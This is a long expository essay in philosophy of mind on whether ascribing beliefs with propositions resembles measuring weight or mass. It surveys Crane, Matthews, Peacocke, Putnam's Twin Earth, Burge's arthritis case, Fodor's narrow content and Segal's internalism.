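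In *The Semantic Reading of Propositionality and Its Relation to Cognitive-Representational Explanations*, Glauer (2015) explains how propositions could play this role. The link between states and propositions is a homomorphism, a mapping that preserves chosen relations but may lose or add others. Ines's beliefs that Bruno outweighs the suitcase and that the suitcase outweighs the cat tend to cause a third belief, that Bruno outweighs the cat. The proposition we use to report this third belief follows logically from the propositions we use to report the first two. Logical consequence among the propositions therefore mirrors causation among the states, so we can predict what Ines will come to believe by working out what follows from what she already believes.

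Nothing else about the propositions needs to have a counterpart in Ines. The number 30 is the sum of 10 and 20, but water at 30°C does not contain a part at 10°C and a part at 20°C. Similarly, the clause "that Bruno is heavier than the cat" has grammatical parts, such as a subject and a verb, and on the Received View Ines's state must have corresponding parts. On Matthews's view it may have them, but the grammar of the report is no reason to think so.

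Glauer applies this to DF, a patient studied by the psychologists David Milner and Melvyn Goodale. DF cannot report which way a slot is turned, but she can post a card through it. The philosopher Jason Stanley holds that knowing how to do something is knowing a proposition, for example that a certain way of moving is a way to post the card. Josefa Toribio objected that DF could not have such propositional knowledge, because she cannot report the slot's orientation. Glauer replies that Stanley's theory is about the propositions we use to describe DF, while Toribio's evidence is about the processes that guide her hand. The description could be correct even if these processes have no sentence-like structure.

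Glauer acknowledges that this freedom creates a problem. Homomorphisms are easy to find, and he thinks that one probably links the structure of propositions to the paths of the sun and stars. We therefore learn almost nothing about a person from the fact that some mapping exists. To learn more, a theorist must describe the states and the propositions separately and specify which mapping links them, and nobody has yet done this fully for belief. Glauer also doubts that the states in question are inside the head. We usually ascribe beliefs on the basis of what people do, what they have seen and what they have been told. He can tell that his reader knows the earth is roughly a sphere without tracing the lesson in which the reader learned it. Propositions might thus be a standard way to summarise people's histories and behaviour. If so, they would index something real, but it might not be the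 inner cause that the analogy was meant to identify.

Weatherall (1996), in *What Do Propositions Measure in Folk Psychology*, reaches the opposite conclusion to Matthews. He argues that the analogy implies an inner language, so anybody who wants to avoid one should give the analogy up. This argument has some force. Addition is useful for weights because it mirrors the heaping of stones, and if the way propositions are built from parts is also useful for predicting what people will think, we can reasonably ask what it mirrors. But it need not mirror inner words. Temperature and pressure can have additive scales even though neither has parts that we can pile up. Weatherall is right that a successful index requires some structure in the states, but showing that this structure is a language takes further evidence.

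### Adding degrees of belief

Beliefs also come in degrees. Suppose Ines would rather have a ticket that pays £10 if Bruno weighs over 25 kilograms than one that pays £10 if a fair coin lands heads. It is then reasonable to infer that her degree of belief, or credence, that he weighs over 25 kilograms is greater than one half. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved a representation theorem for preferences of this sort. If a person's preferences among gambles meet certain conditions, we can represent the person as always choosing the gamble with the highest expected utility:

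expected utility = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

Each p is the probability of a possible circumstance, and each u is the utility, or value to the person, of the prize the gamble would give in that circumstance. The preferences determine a single set of probabilities if we assume that a prize is worth the same in every circumstance. They determine the utilities only up to a choice of zero and unit, as with Celsius temperatures.

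Ines's state now has two indices, the proposition that Bruno weighs over 25 kilograms and a number such as 0.8. Dresner (2014), in *Decision theory, propositional measurement, and unified interpretation*, asks how the two are related. Davidson tried to derive people's meanings, beliefs and preferences from one theory, and Dresner concludes that the attempt fails. He then uses Savage's theorem and the general theory of representation to build an account that treats the meanings of words, the contents of attitudes and the explanation of actions as parts of a single system of measurement.

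A unified account is attractive because Savage's theorem cannot supply the propositions by itself. We can treat Ines's choice as evidence of her credence only if we already know that she understands the ticket to depend on Bruno's weight. If she thought it depended on his age, the same choice would reveal a different belief. The numbers are therefore only as reliable as our identification of the propositions they are assigned to. Philosophers also disagree about whether the measurement of belief should start from preferences. Elliott (2024), in *The Measurement of Subjective Probability*, distinguishes decision-theoretic approaches to measuring belief from epistemic ones, and finds that they have different foundations in measurement theory.

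### A bag of sugar and a belief about snow

Crane argued in 1990 that the analogy between belief and weight breaks down at a crucial point, and he restated the argument in *Numbers and Propositions* (1992), a reply to a critic. A standard bag of sugar weighs 2.2 in pounds and 1 in kilos, but it has only one weight. If belief were like this, different propositions would identify the same belief, depending on our choice of something like a unit.

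Crane looks for something that could correspond to the unit. The type of attitude, such as belief or desire, cannot, because believing that there is no beer and desiring to have some are two different states, whereas 2.2 pounds and 1 kilo are the same weight. A language is a better candidate. An English speaker can report Alf's belief with the sentence "Snow is white", and a French speaker with "La neige est blanche". The sentences are different abstract objects, neither is privileged, and we can translate between them as we convert pounds into kilos.

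But propositions are supposed to be what such sentences have in common. The proposition gives the conditions under which Alf's belief is true, and a belief with other truth conditions would be a different belief. So once we move from sentences to propositions, we have no choice about which one to use. The proposition that snow is white is part of what makes the belief that snow is white the belief it is, whereas the number 2.2 is not part of what makes the sugar's weight what it is.

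Crane thinks that this puts belief on the side of real relations. A son has one particular father, and it makes no sense to say that he has a different father in a different system of units. The distance between London and New York is also a real relation, even though we can state it in miles or kilometres, because the unit affects only which number we pair with the two cities. Since what someone believes, like who someone's father is, does not depend on a choice of units, Crane infers that beliefs probably are relations to propositions, and that the causal problem is as hard as before.

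Joseph Melia replied in 1992 that the same belief can be paired with different propositions. For example, some philosophers identify the proposition that Bruno is heavier than the cat Felix with an ordered list of a relation and two objects. But the list could equally well be ⟨Bruno, heavier than, Felix⟩ or ⟨heavier than, Bruno, Felix⟩. Other philosophers identify the proposition with the set of worlds in which Bruno is heavier than Felix. They could just as well have chosen the function that assigns 1 to those worlds and 0 to all others. Melia concluded that the object to which a believer is related depends on an arbitrary choice, just as the number that states a weight depends on the choice of unit.

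Crane accepts that these choices are arbitrary but denies that they matter. We use propositions as the things that are true or false and as ways people take the world to be. The two lists do not differ in either respect, so Crane says that they play the same "proposition-role", but he denies that one belief can go with two proposition-roles. He adds that the same harmless choice arises with numbers. If numbers are sets, the number 3 could be {∅, {∅}, {∅, {∅}}} or {{{∅}}}, and arithmetic works equally well with both. In *Propositions, numbers, and the problem of arbitrary identification*, Moore also compares the choice of stand-ins for propositions with this older puzzle about numbers, which Paul Benacerraf made famous.

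Suppose we stipulate one set for each number and one list for each proposition. We still have to choose between pounds and kilos to state the weight of the sugar, but we have no further choice to make to state Alf's belief. This is a good answer to Melia, because Melia's examples concern what numbers and propositions are made of, while Crane's objection concerns how we use them to measure.

### Could another scheme use different propositions?

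Crane's objection depends on the premise that a different proposition always means a different belief. This is true within our ordinary way of reporting beliefs, just as different numbers of kilograms always mean different weights within the metric system. The analogy needs a second system, which would report the same beliefs with different propositions. Crane treats it as a truism that no such system is possible, and says that anyone who disagrees needs more than the analogy to prove otherwise.

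Green (1999), in *Attitude ascription's affinity to measurement*, explores what would follow if there were such a system. Suppose that two ways of interpreting a person use different propositions, but both capture everything empirically significant about what the person thinks and says. Then only what the two have in common is real, just as only what pounds and kilos have in common is a fact about the sugar. Green contrasts decision theory with everyday talk of beliefs and desires, and concludes that the division into belief and desire, like the choice of propositions, would be an artefact of the scheme.

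Gambles show how this could happen. If Ines is indifferent between a ticket that pays £10 if it rains tomorrow and one that pays £10 if it stays dry, we could say that she thinks rain as likely as not and values the money equally in either case. Or we could say that she gives rain a probability of 1/3 but values £10 twice as much on a wet day, perhaps because she would need a taxi. Since 1/3 × 2 equals 2/3 × 1, both descriptions predict the same indifference. They would also agree about every other bet on tomorrow's weather if the second description counted every prize as worth twice as much on a wet day. Savage's assumption that a prize is worth the same in every circumstance rules out the second description, but the bets do not. Ines could also tell us what she thinks, so this example does not establish that any two complete interpretations would be equally good. Green's conclusion is conditional,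 and it remains to be shown that its condition is ever met.

Ascribing a belief seems to be like stating a weight in a more modest case that Carr describes. We can say that Ines has a credence of 0.8 in the proposition that Bruno weighs over 25 kilograms, or that she simply believes, without degrees, that it is 80 per cent probable that he does. The probability in the content of this second belief cannot be an objective chance, because someone who knows that a coin is biased three to one, but not which way, may have a credence of 0.5 in heads while being certain that the chance is either 0.75 or 0.25. Carr therefore models the content as a set of pairs, each made up of a possible world and a function that assigns subjective probabilities. Both descriptions of Ines can fit exactly the same dispositions to think and act, and Carr concludes that, if the measurement analogy holds, there is no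 psychological difference between them. Similarly, we can report a bird's movement as a speed and a direction, or as a single velocity that combines them, and it would be pointless to ask which report gives its true movement.

These are different propositions, since the first concerns only Bruno's weight and the second concerns its probability. Crane could reply that the second scheme changes the attitude as well as the content, so neither proposition identifies the state by itself. That reply is fair, but making it means conceding that which proposition goes with a state depends partly on how we divide the state into attitude and content. In an abstract on PhilPapers, Matthews also questions Crane's sort of premise on other grounds, doubting whether that-clauses in certain attitude reports specify the truth conditions of the attitudes at all.

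Even so, the choice Carr describes is much narrower than a choice of units. The two contents are closely related, and nothing in the example would let us index Ines's state with a proposition about teapots. A realist about belief can accept this much freedom. As Carr says, we do not doubt that a bird is flying at 20 miles per hour just because we could have given its speed in kilometres per hour.

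### An index that needs no unit

Even if Crane is right that each belief goes with exactly one proposition, it does not follow that believing is a relation to that proposition, because some uses of numbers involve no unit either. Ludwig (1994), in *Blueprint for a Science of Mind*, gives the example of a desk with one computer on it. Someone who counts two computers has made a mistake, not used another scale. We can count shoes or pairs of shoes and get different numbers, but then we are counting different things. Measurement theorists call a count an absolute scale, meaning that any change to the numbers changes what they represent.

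Yet nobody thinks the desk has one computer on it because the desk stands in some relation to the number 1. We can report the same fact without the number by saying that some computer is on the desk and every computer on the desk is that one.

Atomic numbers resemble beliefs even more closely. Gold's is 79 whatever units we choose, and an atom with 78 protons would be platinum. The number is as essential to gold as Crane thinks a proposition is to a belief. But gold behaves as it does because its atoms have that many protons, which hold the same number of electrons in place, not because it is related to an abstract object. An index can therefore be unique and essential even if the thing it indexes stands in no real relation to it, so Crane's comparison with sons does not settle the matter. Neither sons nor counts involve units, but we can describe the desk fully without mentioning the number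 1, whereas we cannot describe what makes someone a particular man's son without mentioning that man.

The question for belief is then whether we can describe the state that a proposition picks out without mentioning any proposition. Elementary logic provides such a description for counting, and physics provides one for gold, but we do not yet have one for belief. Crane is right about this part of the problem when he asks for an account of the properties that produce a belief's effects and make it true that a thinker is related to a given proposition. The analogy shows that such an account could resolve the causal problem, but it does not provide the account.

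### Are concepts parts of the thinker or parts of the scale?

Many philosophers think that propositions have parts, and that the proposition that Bruno is heavy has a part corresponding to HEAVY. If propositions are an index, it is unclear what follows about Ines, because the parts of an index need not correspond to parts of what it indexes. The numeral "30" contains a 3, but no part of a 30-kilogram dog corresponds to it, and the 3 would disappear if we gave the weight in pounds. The parts of the formula "H₂O", an H with a 2 and an O, do correspond to parts of a water molecule. Concepts belong only to the scale if propositions are like numerals, but they are also parts of the thinker if propositions are like chemical formulas.

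Peacocke, who thinks that concepts are abstract objects, addresses this question in the article *The Metaphysics of Concepts* (1991) and in the fourth chapter of his book *A Study of Concepts* (1992). In his example, John believes that Lincoln Plaza is square. As Ludwig reports the proposal, this amounts to two claims. The first is that John is in a state with a certain relational property, R. The second links R to the index: the content that Lincoln Plaza is square is the only content such that, necessarily, a state is a belief with that content exactly when it has R. If the second claim is a necessary truth, we can say everything about John by saying that he is in a state with R, without mentioning the abstract content.

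Ludwig explains this by comparing it to the case of the computer on the desk. "There is one computer" also combines a fact about the desk with a general truth about which number goes with facts of that kind, and the number can be eliminated in the same way. Peacocke's proposal is therefore more like counting than like weighing a bag of sugar. It involves no unit, so Crane's objection does not apply to it.

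Peacocke uses concepts to explain where R comes from. Each concept has a possession condition, which states what a thinker must be like to have it. His simplest example is AND. A thinker has this concept if there is some concept C for which the thinker finds three forms of inference compelling: from p and q to p C q, from p C q to p, and from p C q to q. The thinker must find them compelling because of their form, and not because they follow from something else. For LINCOLN PLAZA and SQUARE, the conditions concern what the thinker is willing to judge on seeing the plaza or a square thing, and in other circumstances. Combining the conditions for all the concepts in a content is supposed to yield R for the whole belief.

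On this account, a concept is part of the scale, but possessing it is a fact about the thinker. The account would meet Crane's demand if the conditions for possessing a concept could be stated without mentioning attitudes. Ludwig doubts that they can. One of the conditions in Peacocke's sketch applies when John takes his experience at face value and takes it for granted that the object belongs to a certain range, and both look like attitudes with contents of their own. If so, the condition reintroduces the abstract objects. Ludwig also finds it extremely implausible that a concept's role in someone's thinking always determines what the concept refers to. This would require that only one assignment of references could make the thinker come out rational, and he says that Peacocke gives no argument for that. Counting is easier in both respects, since we can describe the desk in purely logical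 terms and only one number fits.

The working assumption that concepts are mental representations requires propositions to be more like chemical formulas. One argument for this is the large number of thoughts that people can have. Margolis and Laurence cite an estimate by the psychologist George Miller, who assumed about ten choices for each word in a twenty-word sentence. This gives 10²⁰ sentences that we could understand, or about a billion for each of the brain's 10¹¹ neurons. But a large number of possibilities is not decisive by itself, since a dog could have any of infinitely many weights even though weights have no grammar.

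The way people gain new thoughts is better evidence. When Ines learns that the neighbour has a cat called Felix, she can at once think that Felix is heavy, that Felix is wet and that Felix is heavier than the suitcase. A dog that reaches a new weight does not gain the ability to reach dozens of others. Something in Ines must explain this pattern. An inner symbol for Felix that can combine with her other symbols would explain it neatly, but Peacocke explains it without assuming a symbol. In his view, to have the concept HEAVY is to know what it would be for any suitable object to be heavy, and this knowledge applies to Felix as soon as Ines can think about him. So the pattern shows that the parts of propositions correspond to something lasting in the thinker, but this could be an ability instead of a symbol.

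If psychologists found that mental states have no such parts, the thought that birds fly and the thought that birds eat would share nothing inside the thinker. Margolis and Laurence would then prefer to say that there are no concepts. One could still say that both thoughts involve the concept BIRD, understood as an abstract part of two propositions, but this concept would have no effects of its own, and a full account of the mind could do without it. Reports such as "Ines believes that birds fly" might still be as accurate and useful as ever.

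## Is content internal like shape, or relational like weight and attraction?

Even if Ines's concept DOG is a part of her, its content may depend on things outside her, as Bruno's weight depends on the planet he is standing on. We can test whether a property depends on a thing's surroundings by imagining an exact duplicate of the thing and asking whether the duplicate must have the property too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* gives the example of a penny in someone's pocket. An exact duplicate must have the same shape but need not be in anyone's pocket, so shape is intrinsic to the penny and being in a pocket is not.

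Suppose Ines, who has a mass of 60 kilograms, is on Earth and an exact duplicate of her is on the Moon. They have the same shape and mass, but Ines weighs about 589 newtons and her duplicate about 97. Attraction is more obviously relational, since its strength depends on a second body and the distance to it. Internalists think that content resembles shape and mass, so exact duplicates always think the same things. Externalists think that duplicates in different surroundings can have different thoughts.

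### Twin Earth and the arthritis case

Hilary Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, imagined a planet called Twin Earth. It is almost exactly like Earth, and people there even speak English, but the liquid in its rivers and taps is not H₂O. It has a long chemical formula that Putnam shortens to XYZ, though it looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst. In 1750, when no chemist could have told the two liquids apart, a man called Oscar lives on Earth and his duplicate lives on Twin Earth. They have the same feelings and the same inner monologue. Yet Putnam thinks that Oscar's word "water" refers to H₂O and his duplicate's refers to XYZ. (Oscar's body is mostly water, so the two could not really be exact duplicates. Putnam has another example, involving aluminium and molybdenum pans, that avoids this problem.)

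Putnam argues that even in 1750 the word "water" did not cover both liquids. When we explain the word by pointing at a glass, we mean whatever is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass, and it can take a great deal of science to find out what is the same liquid. So if Oscar had called a sample of XYZ "water", he would have made a mistake, even though nobody alive could have corrected him. Putnam adds that he cannot tell elms from beeches and has the same idea of both, but his word "elm" still refers only to elms. He concludes that "'meanings' just ain't in the head".

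Tyler Burge extended this argument from words to beliefs, as Ball (2007) recounts in *Twin-Earth Externalism and Concept Possession*. When Oscar and his duplicate both say "Water is wet", Oscar believes that water is wet, while his duplicate has a belief about XYZ.

Burge's earlier paper, *Individualism and the mental* (1979), describes a case that depends on other people instead of chemistry. A man has many true beliefs about his arthritis, such as that he has had it for years and that it hurts more in his wrists than in his ankles. He also believes that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. Burge then imagines that the man has exactly the same body, sensations and history, but lives in a community where doctors also use the word "arthritis" for other rheumatic ailments, including the one in his thigh.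 Nobody there has taught him a word that means arthritis. Burge concludes that in this second situation the man has no beliefs about arthritis, and what he tells his doctor may well be true.

Gabriel Segal, an internalist, finds it odd to say that someone who thinks arthritis can occur in the thigh has the concept of arthritis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he suggests that this person has a different concept and mistakenly connects it with our word. But Burge's patient accepts the correction and asks what else could be wrong with his thigh. If he had been using a different concept that applied to thighs, the doctor would have corrected only his vocabulary, and he could have insisted that he was right about his leg. Burge's interpretation therefore seems better for people who defer to experts in this way, though it is less convincing for those who would not.

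Putnam's slogan makes externalism sound stranger than it is. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Foundations of Mind* explains, Burge thinks meanings are in the head, but that facts about the outside world help determine which meanings they are. Similarly, Bruno's weight depends on the Earth but is still a property of Bruno.

### Narrow content as mass

Many philosophers accept these cases but think that Oscar and his duplicate also have something mental in common. Content is wide if it depends on the thinker's surroundings and narrow if exact duplicates must share it. On this compromise, a thought can have both kinds of content, as Bruno has both a weight and a mass.

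In 1987 Fodor developed an idea of narrow content that Stephen White had also proposed a few years earlier. On this view, narrow content is a rule, or function, that takes a context and gives a wide content. We can think of Bruno's mass in the same way, as a rule that takes the strength of gravity and gives a weight.

| What stays the same | Result on Earth | Result elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Bruno's mass, 30 kg | 294 newtons | 49 newtons on the Moon |
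| Narrow content of Oscar's concept WATER | H₂O | XYZ on Twin Earth |

The context has to include the thinker's past. If a spaceship took Oscar to Twin Earth, he would still be thinking about H₂O when he landed, and would mistake the local liquid for it. After some years, his thoughts might gradually come to be about XYZ without his noticing. Bruno's weight depends only on where he is now. To behave like wide content, it would have to stay near 294 newtons for months after he reached the Moon and then slowly fall to 49.

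The parallel with mass also works well because two beliefs can have the same wide content but different effects. In the same way, an object of about 180 kilograms on the Moon weighs the same as Bruno does on Earth, but is six times as hard to accelerate. Egan (1991), in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic*, reports an example of two such beliefs from Brian Loar. Paul, an English speaker, believes that he has arthritis in his ankles. In Paris he hears of a disease called "arthrite", does not realise that this is the French word for arthritis, and decides that he has that in his ankles too. He also believes, in English, that he should take aspirin if he has arthritis in his ankles, but only the first of his two beliefs about his ankles leads him to conclude that he should take it.

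But we can measure Bruno's mass without knowing what he weighs on various planets. A pan balance gives 30 kilograms on the Moon too, because the weaker gravity there affects both pans equally. We have no comparable way to state a narrow content, because English words have wide contents. Even "liquid" has a wide content, since there could be a planet where people use the word for very fine powders. So we can't state the narrow content that Oscar and his duplicate share by describing a clear liquid that falls from the sky and fills the lakes around here. *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax* (Stich 2011) uses as an epigraph Fodor's own description of his view as "a 'no content' account of narrow content".

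Stephen Stich thinks the problem of expression is easy to solve. We can put a sentence in brackets and let it stand for every brain state with that wide content, along with all physical duplicates of those states. But this puts Oscar's belief that water is wet in the same class as a chemist's, although the two think about water very differently. It is rather like trying to sort objects by mass but grouping together everything that weighs 294 newtons somewhere, which would put Bruno with the object on the Moon.

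A law also relates mass to weight, so we can work out what an object would weigh even on planets nobody has visited. Fodor proposes that each concept has a function from contexts to contents, but he doesn't say how to work out its values. Nearly any pairing of contexts with contents would qualify as such a function, including pairings no mind could compute.

A further difficulty is that narrow content, defined in this way, is neither true nor false. If Lake Superior were full of XYZ, the thought "Lake Superior is full of water" would be true for Oscar's duplicate and false for Oscar. One response is to evaluate the thought in each possible situation by using the wide content it would have in that same situation. Suppose Oscar looks at a beaker and thinks that it contains water:

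| Liquid from which he acquired his concept | Liquid in the beaker | His thought |
|---|---|---|
| XYZ | XYZ | True |
| H₂O | H₂O | True |
| H₂O | Sulphuric acid | False |

Philosophers call this pattern of truth and falsity a diagonal proposition, because the values lie along the diagonal of a larger table. It gives the thought truth conditions that Oscar and his duplicate can share. But we have to decide what counts as the same thought in a different situation, and Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker argue that the obvious answers all fail. If we require only the same inner symbol, we include situations in which that symbol means that dogs have fur. If we require the same wide content, we leave out Oscar's duplicate. If we require the same narrow content, we assume what we want to explain. Mass doesn't raise this problem, because we can tell whether the dog who went to the Moon is Bruno.

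Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne raise a related objection in *Narrow Content* (2018). Suppose two duplicates sit in identical offices, one in room 250 and the other in room 251, and each thinks "I am in room 250". Their thoughts have the same narrow content and occur in the same world, yet only one is true. So the truth of a narrow content has to be relative to a person and a time as well as to a world. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne argue that it would have to be relative to further things too, until narrow content no longer deserved to be called content.

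Fodor's function therefore describes how wide content varies but doesn't identify what stays the same. Similarly, someone could know what Bruno weighed on several planets without ever having heard of mass.

### Does science need only internal properties?

Fodor argued on general grounds that psychology must nevertheless use narrow content. Sciences classify things by their causal powers, meaning what they would bring about in each possible set of circumstances. Exact duplicates have the same causal powers. If Oscar and his duplicate changed places, each would get from the tap what the other used to get. Lifting a 100-kilogram load on the Moon does not make an astronaut stronger than someone who fails to lift it on Earth, because a fair comparison would put them both in the same place. So a scientific psychology should classify the thoughts of duplicates together.

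Egan describes how Fodor illustrated this. In his example, every particle in the universe counts as an H-particle when a certain coin of Fodor's is heads up, and as a T-particle when it is tails up. Fodor can change every particle's type by turning the coin over. It would be absurd for physics to use these types, since the coin makes no difference to what the particles do. Fodor thought it would be equally misguided for psychologists to distinguish Oscar's thoughts from his duplicate's.

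In a 1978 article, Stich also argued that psychological explanations should mention only what duplicates share, but he drew a very different conclusion. He accepted that ordinary beliefs do not meet this condition, and took this as a reason for scientific psychology to do without content altogether.

Burge replies to Fodor that causes can be local even if the way we classify their effects is not. Water affects Oscar only by affecting his eyes, mouth and skin, but we can still classify the resulting states by what normally produces them. A heart and an organ that pumps waste might be so alike that a surgeon could swap them, yet biologists would have good reason to count them as different organs. Egan adds that geologists distinguish igneous from sedimentary rocks by how they formed. If animals just like pterodactyls evolved today from other ancestors, biologists would treat them as a new species.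 She also imagines two identical answering machines that produce the same sounds. One belongs to a single person and plays the message "I love you". The other belongs to the Isle of View Hotel and gives the hotel's name. A linguist would count these as different messages without supposing that the machines differ inside.

In *Reference, Causal Powers, Externalist Intuitions and Unicorns*, Segal agrees that Fodor's argument fails, although he would like its conclusion to be true. He points out that an exact duplicate of Jupiter would not be a planet if it did not orbit a star. Fodor had allowed for planets by saying that being a planet affects what a thing can bump into. But then Jupiter and its duplicate have different causal powers, and the claim that duplicates always share them is false. Segal thinks that "causal power" has two meanings. If Lara can bench-press 250 pounds on Earth, she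 could manage 1,500 on the Moon. Her potential is the same in both places, but what she can actually lift is different, and sciences use both notions. Even Fodor's coin could affect what happens to particles, because someone could build a machine that detects them, checks the coin and sorts them accordingly. H-particles are useless to physicists only because nature contains hardly any such machines.

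In 1991 Fodor conceded that sciences use relational properties everywhere, and offered a narrower argument. Thoughts about water cause people to drill for water, and thoughts about XYZ cause them to drill for XYZ, but this difference in effects follows from how we describe the causes. A real difference in causal power, he argued, should produce effects that are not conceptually tied to it. Baker (1994), in *Content and Context*, answers with a story about a quiz show. In English, "jade" applies to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. In another community, it applies only to jadeite. Two duplicates, one from each community, appear on their local shows. Each is asked to identify a piece of nephrite and says "The stone is jade". The English speaker wins the grand prize and the other wins nothing. Nothing in the concept of a belief about jade implies that it will win anyone a prize, so the difference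 in wide content passes Fodor's test. By the mid-1990s, Fodor himself had given up the idea that narrow content is important for psychology.

So no general principle of science excludes wide content, but it does not follow that psychologists need it. Loar imagines that we find a diary with the entry "No swimming today; the water is too rough". We can explain why the writer stayed on the beach without knowing whether she lived on Earth or Twin Earth, and if we gave a different explanation for each case, we would miss what the two have in common. Egan finds this persuasive and thinks psychology will probably turn out to be about internal states, though nothing obliges it to be. But physicists use both mass, to explain how hard we must push a crate to get it moving on ice, and weight, to explain whether a shelf will hold it. Psychologists might similarly need narrow content to explain why Oscar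 turns on the tap and wide content to explain why he ends up with what he wanted.

### Segal's internalism

Segal thinks that the ordinary content of concepts such as WATER and TIGER is already narrow, so most concepts need only one kind of content, which is internal like shape rather than relational like weight. He starts from concepts that apply to nothing, such as WITCH and PHLOGISTON. People reasoned with these concepts and acted on them, although nothing in the world could supply a wide content. If WITCH can explain what people do even though there are no witches, it is not obvious why the content of TIGER should depend on real tigers.

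Segal also doubts that people use words for natural things as Putnam supposed. On Putnam's account, when science reveals that we have been applying a word to things of different kinds, we should correct ourselves. But we usually carry on as before. People still use "cat" for civet cats, although these belong to a different family. Segal suggests that such concepts apply to "motleys", things that people group together by features they know or by other facts about how they think. TREE, for example, covers both oaks and palms. Oscar's WATER and his duplicate's would then each apply to both H₂O and XYZ.

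Segal and the anthropologist Scott Atran put a Twin Earth question to Maya people in Yucatan who had little or no scientific education. They asked them to imagine birds in a distant land that look, move and sound exactly like the local chachalacas but do not share their ancestry. Twenty people said these birds would be chachalacas, 17 said they would not, and 4 said "maybe". Segal thinks this supports his view but does not settle the matter. The result makes it risky for philosophers to assume that everyone shares their intuitions about Twin Earth. But because the answers were so evenly divided, it gives little reason to think that everyone's concept is a motley.

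Segal makes one exception, tentatively accepting that the reference of names and of thoughts such as "that man" is a kind of wide content that matters to psychology. His internalism about general concepts therefore does not rule out an external component in Ines's thoughts about Bruno.

### Content and motion

McGinn's *Analysis of Matter* offers externalists a different physical model, motion. To say that the Earth moves seems to describe the Earth alone, but on a relational account it means that the Earth changes its position relative to something else, which may be very far away. Even Newton's absolute motion is motion relative to space. McGinn thinks that philosophers made a similar discovery about content, which had seemed to be a matter of the thinker's inner state but turned out to involve other things. He does not extend this account to shape, mass or charge, which are not relational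 in this way. He also thinks that we have two legitimate concepts of motion, one relative to other objects and one relative to space, and he likens them to the concepts of weight and mass. He thinks we may likewise have two concepts of content.

Motion is in one way a better model than weight. Gravity acts on Bruno's body, so his paws spread a little more when he stands on the Earth than on the Moon. In the Twin Earth story, the surroundings must affect content without affecting anything inside the thinker. Similarly, two identical dogs asleep on trains travelling smoothly at different speeds differ in their motion but not internally. No mechanism has to change anything inside a sleeping dog to make it true that he is moving at 100 kilometres per hour relative to a cow in a field. This helps with Fodor's worry that the environment could not change the causal powers of Oscar's mental states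 without affecting his brain, unless there was some mysterious mechanism.

However, the same dog is at rest relative to his seat, and both descriptions are equally correct. Content does not seem to allow this choice. Oscar's thought is about H₂O, and it would be wrong to say it is about XYZ relative to Twin Earth, because his own history determines which surroundings count. The comparison shows that an apparently internal property can be relational, but we need cases such as Putnam's and Burge's to tell whether content is relational.

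### How far does aboutness resemble attraction?

Even if content depends on things outside the thinker, picturing a thought as drawn towards its object is wrong in several ways, leaving aside whether reference comes in degrees.

Attraction is mutual, but thinking about something need not be. The Earth pulls Bruno with a force of 294 newtons, and Bruno pulls the Earth with the same force. Exchanging the two masses in Newton's formula doesn't change the result. By contrast, Ines can think about Bruno while he is asleep and not thinking about anything, and people can think about mountains, which cannot think.

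Attraction also depends on distance. If Bruno were twice as far from the centre of the Earth, the force on him would fall to a quarter, about 74 newtons. Ines's thought that he is heavy would be no less about him if she had it in Australia. Every mass also attracts every other, so Ines and Bruno's identical twin attract each other even if she has never thought about him. Nor does attraction depend on what a thing is called. Anything that attracted George Orwell also attracted Eric Blair, whereas someone could wonder about Orwell for years without realising that the thoughts were about Blair. When philosophers talk of "reference magnetism", they mean that some things are better candidates than others for what a word refers to, not that those things exert a force.

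Time raises a further problem, because Newton's formula applies to two bodies at the same moment. Segal imagines that Lara, now an archaeologist, reads about an ancient Egyptian priestess called Nefertoti and finds her remains near Luxor. Lara's thoughts are about Nefertoti because of a chain of uses of the name, which began with people who knew the priestess and passed through a scribe to Lara. The remains exert a slight gravitational pull on Lara, but the woman she is thinking about has been dead for thousands of years. As Ball notes, we can also refer to the first baby to be born next century, although nothing about that baby has yet affected us. He argues that externalists need not require contact with the things we think about, even for natural kinds, so content may depend on surroundings without depending on a link to each object of thought.

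Reference does not directly cause behaviour either, even when it has a causal history. Suppose Lara's papyrus is a fake and the forger made up the name "Nefertoti" by chance. Other documents about the real Nefertoti exist, so Lara follows the same trail and finds the same remains. Her original thoughts were not about the priestess, but they had the same effects. Segal still thinks reference is useful in explanations, because people who have a concept of something are often also in a position to learn about it. Reference is therefore a sign of what someone may achieve, unlike attraction, which directly changes how bodies move.

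The requirement that both things in a relation exist, which troubled Brentano, affects reference and content differently. Segal accepts that reference is a real relation and that it requires both things to exist, as attraction does. He imagines an Egyptian, Ahmenphut, who prays to the sun god Ra to end a heatwave. Ra does not exist, so Ahmenphut's concept refers to nothing, but it still has a content that helps to explain the prayer. Segal also supposes that we introduce the name "Zippy" for whoever invented the magnifying glass. The name refers to a person only if that person alone invented the magnifying glass, but we can understand this condition whether or not anybody meets it.

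The gravitational counterpart to a reference condition is a field, not a force between two bodies. At twice the Earth's radius from its centre, the field has a strength of about 2.45 newtons per kilogram. We can use this to work out how strongly a dog would be pulled if placed there, even if the spot is empty. A reference condition likewise specifies what a thought would be about if a suitable thing existed. Unlike a field, which acts on any mass that enters it, the condition for "Zippy" excludes everyone except the inventor.

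## Does meaning come in amounts?

Physicists can give the strength of a gravitational field at any point in newtons per kilogram. There seems to be no comparable unit for how strongly the name "Bruno" refers to Bruno. McGinn regards this as a clue to what reference is. McGinn thinks reference is a relation only in a loose sense because, unlike the relations we find in nature, it doesn't have degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003), by contrast, takes it for granted that reference is a relation.

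### McGinn's argument from degrees

McGinn's standard examples are relations that come in degrees, such as distance. One town can be slightly or much further away than another, and every distance consists of shorter ones. Two cars can almost touch, and a collision can be gentle or violent. People love some friends more than others. But a word cannot almost refer to something, and no name is more referential than another. Philosophers have likened referring to seeing, grasping and reaching, and McGinn thinks these comparisons fail for the same reason. Someone can see the Empire State Building partially or in poor light, but cannot refer to it in either way. In this respect reference is more like identity, which has no degrees either.

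McGinn makes the same point about general words. The Sun pulls harder on some planets than on others, and its light reaches them with different intensities, but the word "planet" applies equally to every planet, including undiscovered ones in deep space. No instrument can detect the word applying to them.

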